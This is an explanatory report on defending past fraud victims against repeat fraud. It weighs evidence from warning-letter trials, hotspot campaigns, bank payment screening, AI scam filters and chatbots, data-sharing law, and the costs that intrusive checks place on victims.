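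Defenses that wait for victims to report fraud miss people who don't know they are being defrauded. According to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*, 78% of the 3,780 people whom the FBI's Operation Level Up warned in 2025 didn't know. A bank can also mistake a repeat victim for a new one when the earlier losses went through another bank.

Better evidence on new reports may come from a trial by the City of London Police. The College of Policing's *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT* describes a plan to randomly assign 2,000 to 3,000 victims to a standard letter, an improved letter, a website, a video or a phone call, then count repeat victimization over 12 months. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, but the college still listed it as ongoing in June. If the five groups are equal and 12% of victims would otherwise lose money again, the trial could reliably detect the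 effect of a phone call only if the call cut that share to about 7% or less.

Chronic victims are easier to recognize, because they pay so often, but harder to reach with a warning. The UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* cites a finding by Trading Standards, the local consumer-protection service, that some known victims get up to 70 fraudulent letters a day. At 70 a day, a victim who was mailed a warning every two weeks would get nearly a thousand fraudulent letters for each warning.

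Police officers who visit victims can also notify the victims' banks. UK Finance's *Vulnerable victims notifications*, a 2023 article from the banking trade body, reports that these notices had helped more than 500 customers since 2021, and that 40% of the notices revealed a vulnerability the bank didn't know about. Eighteen police forces had joined by then, so the scheme had helped an average of fewer than 30 people per force. The article doesn't report how many of these customers lost money again.

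The best-documented method of finding people who resemble victims uses postcodes. In the College of Policing's *Targeting romance fraud using a citizen-focused approach* (2023), analysts combined three years of romance-fraud reports with Acorn, a commercial dataset that sorts British postcodes into consumer types. Half of the victims were in 17% of places. If those places hold 17% of the population, their residents' risk is about 2.9 times the average, but still tiny compared with a past mail-fraud victim's risk of paying again.

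Greater Manchester Police used the Acorn profiles to choose how to advertise in six hotspots, for example through newspapers or posters in particular supermarkets. In each month of the first year, reported losses were at least 89% lower than a year before. They rose when police paused the work from May to July and fell again after it resumed. The rise during the pause is better evidence that the advertising worked than the first fall, because places chosen for their bad record tend to improve anyway. But a few victims can greatly change the monthly losses of six small areas, and the college reports no comparison with hotspots that got no campaign.

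The evidence for a London campaign against courier fraud, in which a criminal collects cash or bank cards from the victim's home, also lacks a comparison. The UK government reports that offenses causing a loss halved in the three boroughs where the police concentrated their work in early 2025, but gives no figures for other boroughs. Targeting by place should suit courier fraud better than most fraud, because someone has to come to the door. Nobody appears to have tested any protection for people who share a household, an address book or a leaked database with a victim.

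The evidence is weakest for warning everyone. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a short message about criminals who telephone and pose as the bank, the tax authorities or the police. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared customers on either side of the age limit and found no sign that the message reduced fraud. The study included only 247 victims, so it could have missed a small effect, but 149 of them had fallen for telephone fraud, the subject of the message. One of the bank's fraud experts thought it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from the bank.

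Education that people sit through may do better. For *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (2021), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues gave American adults a brief online lesson. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the published version, people who had seen a short video or text showed less interest in fraudulent investments, and the effect lasted at least six months if they got a reminder after three. Burke and colleagues also say such lessons might scare people away from genuine investments.

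### A budget of 10,000 mailings

A consumer agency with the budget for 10,000 pieces of mail could send one warning letter to each of 10,000 households, or the series of five mailings from the Postal Inspection Service trial to each of 2,000. The table applies the trial's results to both plans.

| Households contacted | Would pay a fraudster within four months without a warning | Kept from paying by one letter to each of 10,000 | Kept from paying by five mailings to each of 2,000 | Certainty |
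|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term victims | 31.6% | 296 | 120 | Trial result; 13 to 226 for five mailings |
| Recent repeat victims | 29.2% | −137 (more pay) | 26 | Trial result, but very uncertain; −226 to 278 for five mailings |
| New victims | 8.9% | 237 | 47 | Trial result, but very uncertain; −108 to 202 for five mailings |
| Residents of hotspots | 1.2% | 10 | 4 | Assumed |
| Everyone | 0.4% | 3 | 1 | Assumed |

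Only the result for five mailings to long-term victims is clearly different from zero. More than half of the households in the trial had made 20 or more known payments, so that row mostly describes chronic victims. The last two rows are based on the 1.25% annual fraud rate from the American survey of seven fraud types, multiplied by 2.9 for hotspots, and on the assumption that warnings cut fraud by the same proportion as in the trial. The Danish result suggests that even these estimates are generous.

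At face value, sending one letter to many long-term victims keeps more people from paying than sending five mailings to a few. The single letter's effect may be chance, however, and few agencies know of 10,000 such households. Even the Postal Inspection Service found fewer than 3,000 for its trial. An agency with 2,000 households on file would keep about 59 from paying with one letter each and 120 with the whole series, so the last four mailings would account for about half of the benefit and four-fifths of the postage. The agency could mail everyone once and choose at random who gets the rest, which would show whether the extra mailings are worth sending.

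The savings are small. If each of the 120 households would have sent one average payment of $29, the series saves about 35 cents per mailing. If they all stayed away from fraudsters for good, it might save $14 per mailing. By comparison, KTVU reports that Operation Level Up has reached more than 8,000 people and cut their losses by an estimated $500 million. Even if the true savings were only 5% of that estimate, they would average about $3,100 per person warned. The agents' work costs far more than a mailing, but the type of fraud clearly matters at least as much as the type of victim.

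### After the first payment or after the twentieth

Langton and colleagues argue for early intervention, before people become chronic victims. Their figures also support later intervention, because mail fraud victims who have already paid more times go on to lose more money. The average person who had paid once went on to make 7.6 more payments, worth about $220. Those who had paid four times made 16 more, worth about $470, and those who had paid more than twenty times made 39 more, worth almost $1,200. To save as much money per person, a warning after the first payment would have to be about five times as likely to stop someone for good as a warning after the twentieth.

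Investment fraud reverses this. Suppose someone with $50,000 in savings sends a fraudster $1,000, then $9,000, then $40,000. A bank that steps in after the first payment saves $49,000, after the second $40,000, and after the third nothing. Any bank can use its own records to calculate this remaining loss for each type of fraud. If the remaining loss falls with each payment, the money should go to people who have paid once or twice. Chronic victims should come first if it rises, although a program that also reached first-time payers would help more people.

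First-time and chronic victims also need help at different speeds. First-time mail-fraud victims took months on average to pay again, so a letter within a few weeks would often arrive in time. Postal inspectors hold intercepted envelopes for a few months before returning them. A chronic victim pays about every 20 days and could make four more payments in three months. Chronic victims therefore need constant protection, such as screening every call or checking every payment, rather than occasional warnings.

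### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the boost explanation is right, the bank should quickly undo what the first crime changed. It can replace the card or login, help the customer change their phone number, warn them about recovery scams and hold payments to new payees for a few months. Since criminals can keep using a victim list for more than a year, the bank should extend this protection whenever the customer reports another suspicious call.

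If the flag explanation is right, a few months of checks will only postpone the next loss. Better remedies are a standing limit on large transfers, permanent call screening, a relative who gets an alert about unusual payments, or help with loneliness and debt. Advice alone is a poor substitute, since most of the Home Office's interviewees who had become more careful online went back to their old habits once the shock had passed.

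A bank seldom knows which explanation fits a particular customer, but it can give every new victim the quick protection and then check who is still at risk when that protection ends. In the earlier example of two banks, customers who had gone a year without another fraud still had a 21% risk at the flag bank, compared with 3% at the boost bank. The bank should count attempted frauds as well as losses, because a customer whose payments it has been blocking will have no losses even if many fraudsters are still calling.

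Sometimes an apparent repeat fraud is the first one continuing. The UK government describes a man it calls Jake, whom police in Essex found trying to buy £400 in gift cards for a supposed partner after he had sent £3,500 abroad. Officers adjusted his social media settings, gave him advice and referred him to support services, which he declined. Months later, he tried to open a bank account for the same partner, and it emerged that he had sent another £20,000 in gift cards. A caseworker finally convinced him that he was being defrauded, using a questionnaire and checks by phone and video call. A new phone number would not have helped, because he would have given it to the fraudster. In such cases, someone has to change the victim's mind before technical protection can work.

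### Where AI can act

Phone companies can stop calls and messages before the victim sees them. According to the UK government, their filters have blocked more than a billion fraudulent texts since 2022. That figure doesn't show how much money this saved people, since a fraudster can send another text for almost nothing. Google's Scam Detection runs on the phone itself, listens for signs of fraud and warns the user during the call. This suits past victims, who get the most fraudulent calls, but a user who believes the caller can ignore the warning. Daisy, a chatbot that the British phone company O2 introduced in 2024, talks to scammers in the voice of an elderly woman to waste their time, but this will be much less effective against scammers who use chatbots themselves.

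On social platforms, AI can remove a fraudulent advertisement or account before anyone replies. Meta uses facial recognition to check whether a suspicious advertisement misuses a public figure's face. The British interior ministry planned to work with the City of London Police and the National Crime Agency in 2026 to trial a tool that checks websites for signs of fraud and helps investigators request their removal. Fraudsters resist such tools by "cloaking", or showing scanners a harmless page and people the real one. Neither tool uses victims' histories, so they protect past victims in the same way as everyone else.

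A victim's history is most useful for screening payments. In most frauds that trick customers into paying, the real customer makes the payment on a familiar device, so ordinary security checks don't detect the fraud. Mastercard's Consumer Fraud Risk instead scores the payment partly by tracing the accounts the money is about to reach. Such systems also flag genuine payments, and the number flagged for each fraud caught depends on the customer's risk. Suppose a system flags 90% of fraudulent payments to new payees and 1% of genuine ones. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, it flags about 111 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. Among recent victims with fifteen times the risk, the same system flags about seven. A bank can therefore justify questioning recent victims' payments much more often than other customers'.

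After a victim reports fraud, AI can help sort cases and get advice to people quickly. Report Fraud, the British reporting service, offers victims a chatbot and sorts cases by automatic rules that give priority to vulnerable people. Sims writes in *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment* that the average time to review a report and update the victim fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. A 37-day wait would have been too long for many of the repeat victims in Correia's Welsh data. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from AI rather than new staff and systems. Sims also reports that nearly three-quarters of surveyed victims felt safer after getting support, but this is only weak evidence of whether they lost money again.

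### Blocking fraud at its source

Critics of concentrating on past victims would rather stop fraud where it begins. Defenders can't use past losses to identify someone who has never lost money, and in many frauds such people suffer most of the harm. In England and Wales, perfect protection after each person's first fraud of the year would have prevented only 0.7 million of the 4.5 million frauds in the year to March 2026, or 16%. The comparable figure in the mail-fraud files is 88% of payments. The 16% is too low because the survey it comes from undercounts repeats and because people defrauded in earlier years also have a history, but the true figure is probably still far below 88%.

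Much fraud also starts outside the banks' reach. About 70% of British scams in which customers make the payment begin online, according to Retail Banker International. A platform that removes one fraudulent advertisement protects everyone who would have seen it, without recording who is vulnerable. British law has required platforms to tackle fraudulent posts since March 2025, and the government expects duties on paid advertising to take effect in 2027. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Much of the automated market that places advertisements across other websites falls outside these rules.

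Blocking fraud at its source helps people least when criminals already have their details, because a fraudster with a past victim's phone number doesn't need an advertisement to reach them. Each organization should therefore start with the stage of a fraud it sees first. Platforms and phone companies see the approach before anyone pays, so they should put most of their effort into blocking at source. Banks and police often learn of a fraud only after a payment, so they should put most of theirs into protecting past victims. Blocking at source and protecting past victims compete directly only for public money, which a government could divide by estimating, for each type of fraud, the share of losses that comes after a victim's first payment.

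### Sharing data about victims

In a single fraud, a platform may see the advertisement, a phone company the calls, a bank the payment and a police force the report. The British government planned to launch the Online Crime Centre in 2026 to combine data from police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone companies and technology firms. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government’s Latest Fraud Prevention Strategy Examined in New Report* (2026) reports that the centre has a budget of £31 million and follows similar bodies in Singapore and Australia.

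The law only partly supports information sharing. A 2023 act lets firms covered by money-laundering rules share information voluntarily, but most platforms and phone companies aren't covered. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes preventing crime a lawful basis for sharing personal data, but the government concedes that legal uncertainties remain and has asked for evidence on them. Police notices to banks about vulnerable customers are more widely used. Surrey Police describe the scheme as national, with all the major banks taking part, and the government plans to let other professionals, such as victim-care workers, use it too.

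Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains that since October 2024 British banks have had to refund many customers tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and that the sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the money the scheme covered. A bank that stops a recent victim's next payment therefore often saves its own money. The platform where the fraud began pays nothing under this scheme.

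Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, requires whole sectors to take reasonable steps against scams and pass intelligence about them to the regulator. The first sectors covered are planned to be banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data but restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would require payment firms to share fraud data and could make a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up reimburse the bank that refunded the victim.

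American rules are more fragmented. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions that share information with one another about suspected money laundering, but it doesn't cover phone companies or platforms. The Senior Safe Act of 2018 shields trained staff at financial firms who tell the authorities about suspected exploitation of people aged 65 or over. Federal law generally makes banks refund transfers that a customer didn't authorize, but not those a fraudster tricked the customer into making, so an American bank has less of its own money at stake.

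Sharing facts about the fraudster is easier to justify than sharing facts about the victim. The fraudster's phone numbers, website addresses and receiving accounts can circulate widely with little risk to victims. A victim's name should go only to recipients who can act on it, for example by checking that person's payments.

### Harm to the people protected

A bank that knows a customer is a past victim may protect itself by refusing payments or closing the account. Even careful checks will inconvenience people. At the seven-to-one ratio above, a bank that held every flagged payment would delay seven genuine ones, perhaps a house deposit or a funeral bill, for each fraud it stopped. Some of the Home Office's interviewees had already given up online banking out of fear, and heavy checks could lead more people to do the same. Customers should be able to see why the bank is checking them, challenge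 the checks and know when they will end.

Blame can make victims hide the next fraud. Langton and DeLiema advise social workers who protect vulnerable adults to be firm and direct, but to explain how persuasive the fraudsters' tactics are and avoid blaming the victim. Privacy matters for the same reason. In the survey that followed the mailed warnings, 75% of those who answered the question in one group and 64% in the other had told nobody about the fraud. An alert to a joint account holder, or a marker that every branch employee can read, could reveal a fraud that the victim has kept secret.

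Monitoring can be very intrusive. According to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, agents use social media and public records of cryptocurrency transactions to find the people they call. The British government wants platforms to alert police to suspected victims, which could involve analyzing private messages. In one case that UK Finance presents as a success, an officer visiting a fraud victim saw hospital letters about dementia tests and told her bank, which refunded her in full. Other victims might not open the door if they thought an officer would pass on their medical details. Unless the danger is immediate, police should ask victims before sharing such information.

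The worst outcome would be for criminals to steal a register meant to protect past victims and use it to choose targets. At the response rates in the earlier invented example, a register of 100,000 past victims would be worth 50 times as much to them as 100,000 random names, and any notes on loneliness or dementia would make it more valuable. Each bank should therefore keep its own records, answer other organizations' queries with a yes or no, and delete entries when the protection ends. It could also add a few fictitious people with working phone numbers to its records. A fraudulent call to one of those numbers would be an early sign that someone had stolen the data.

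### Signs that the allocation is wrong

The most direct way to check how the budget is split between past victims and other customers is to run a randomized trial within each group. If a dollar spent on other customers prevents more loss than a dollar spent on past victims, the organization should shift money to them. It should also track the share of losses that falls on people with no known earlier fraud. If that share is large and rising, the budget is probably too focused on past victims, although better record matching might show that some of these people had lost money before.

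Timing can also show a mistake. If many second payments go out before protection starts, acting faster would help more than adding people. If remaining losses fall after the first payment while most of the money goes to helping chronic victims, the help is coming too late. If past victims' risk jumps as soon as temporary checks end, those customers need lasting protection.

A bank that concentrates its defenses on past victims should track the harm this causes as closely as the fraud it prevents. It can count the genuine payments it delays for each fraud it stops, and compare account closures and complaints among past victims with those among similar customers. A higher closure rate among past victims would suggest that the bank is using their history to get rid of them.

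Official indicators are a poor guide for these decisions. City of London Police's *Policing Plan Performance Quarter 1 2025/26* defines a repeat victim as someone who reports another fraud within 12 months of contact with the force's victim care unit. The number of repeat victims rose as the unit helped more people, and only 2% of victims answered its satisfaction survey. A fall could mean that the protection was working or that people had stopped reporting, and telling which would require payment records.
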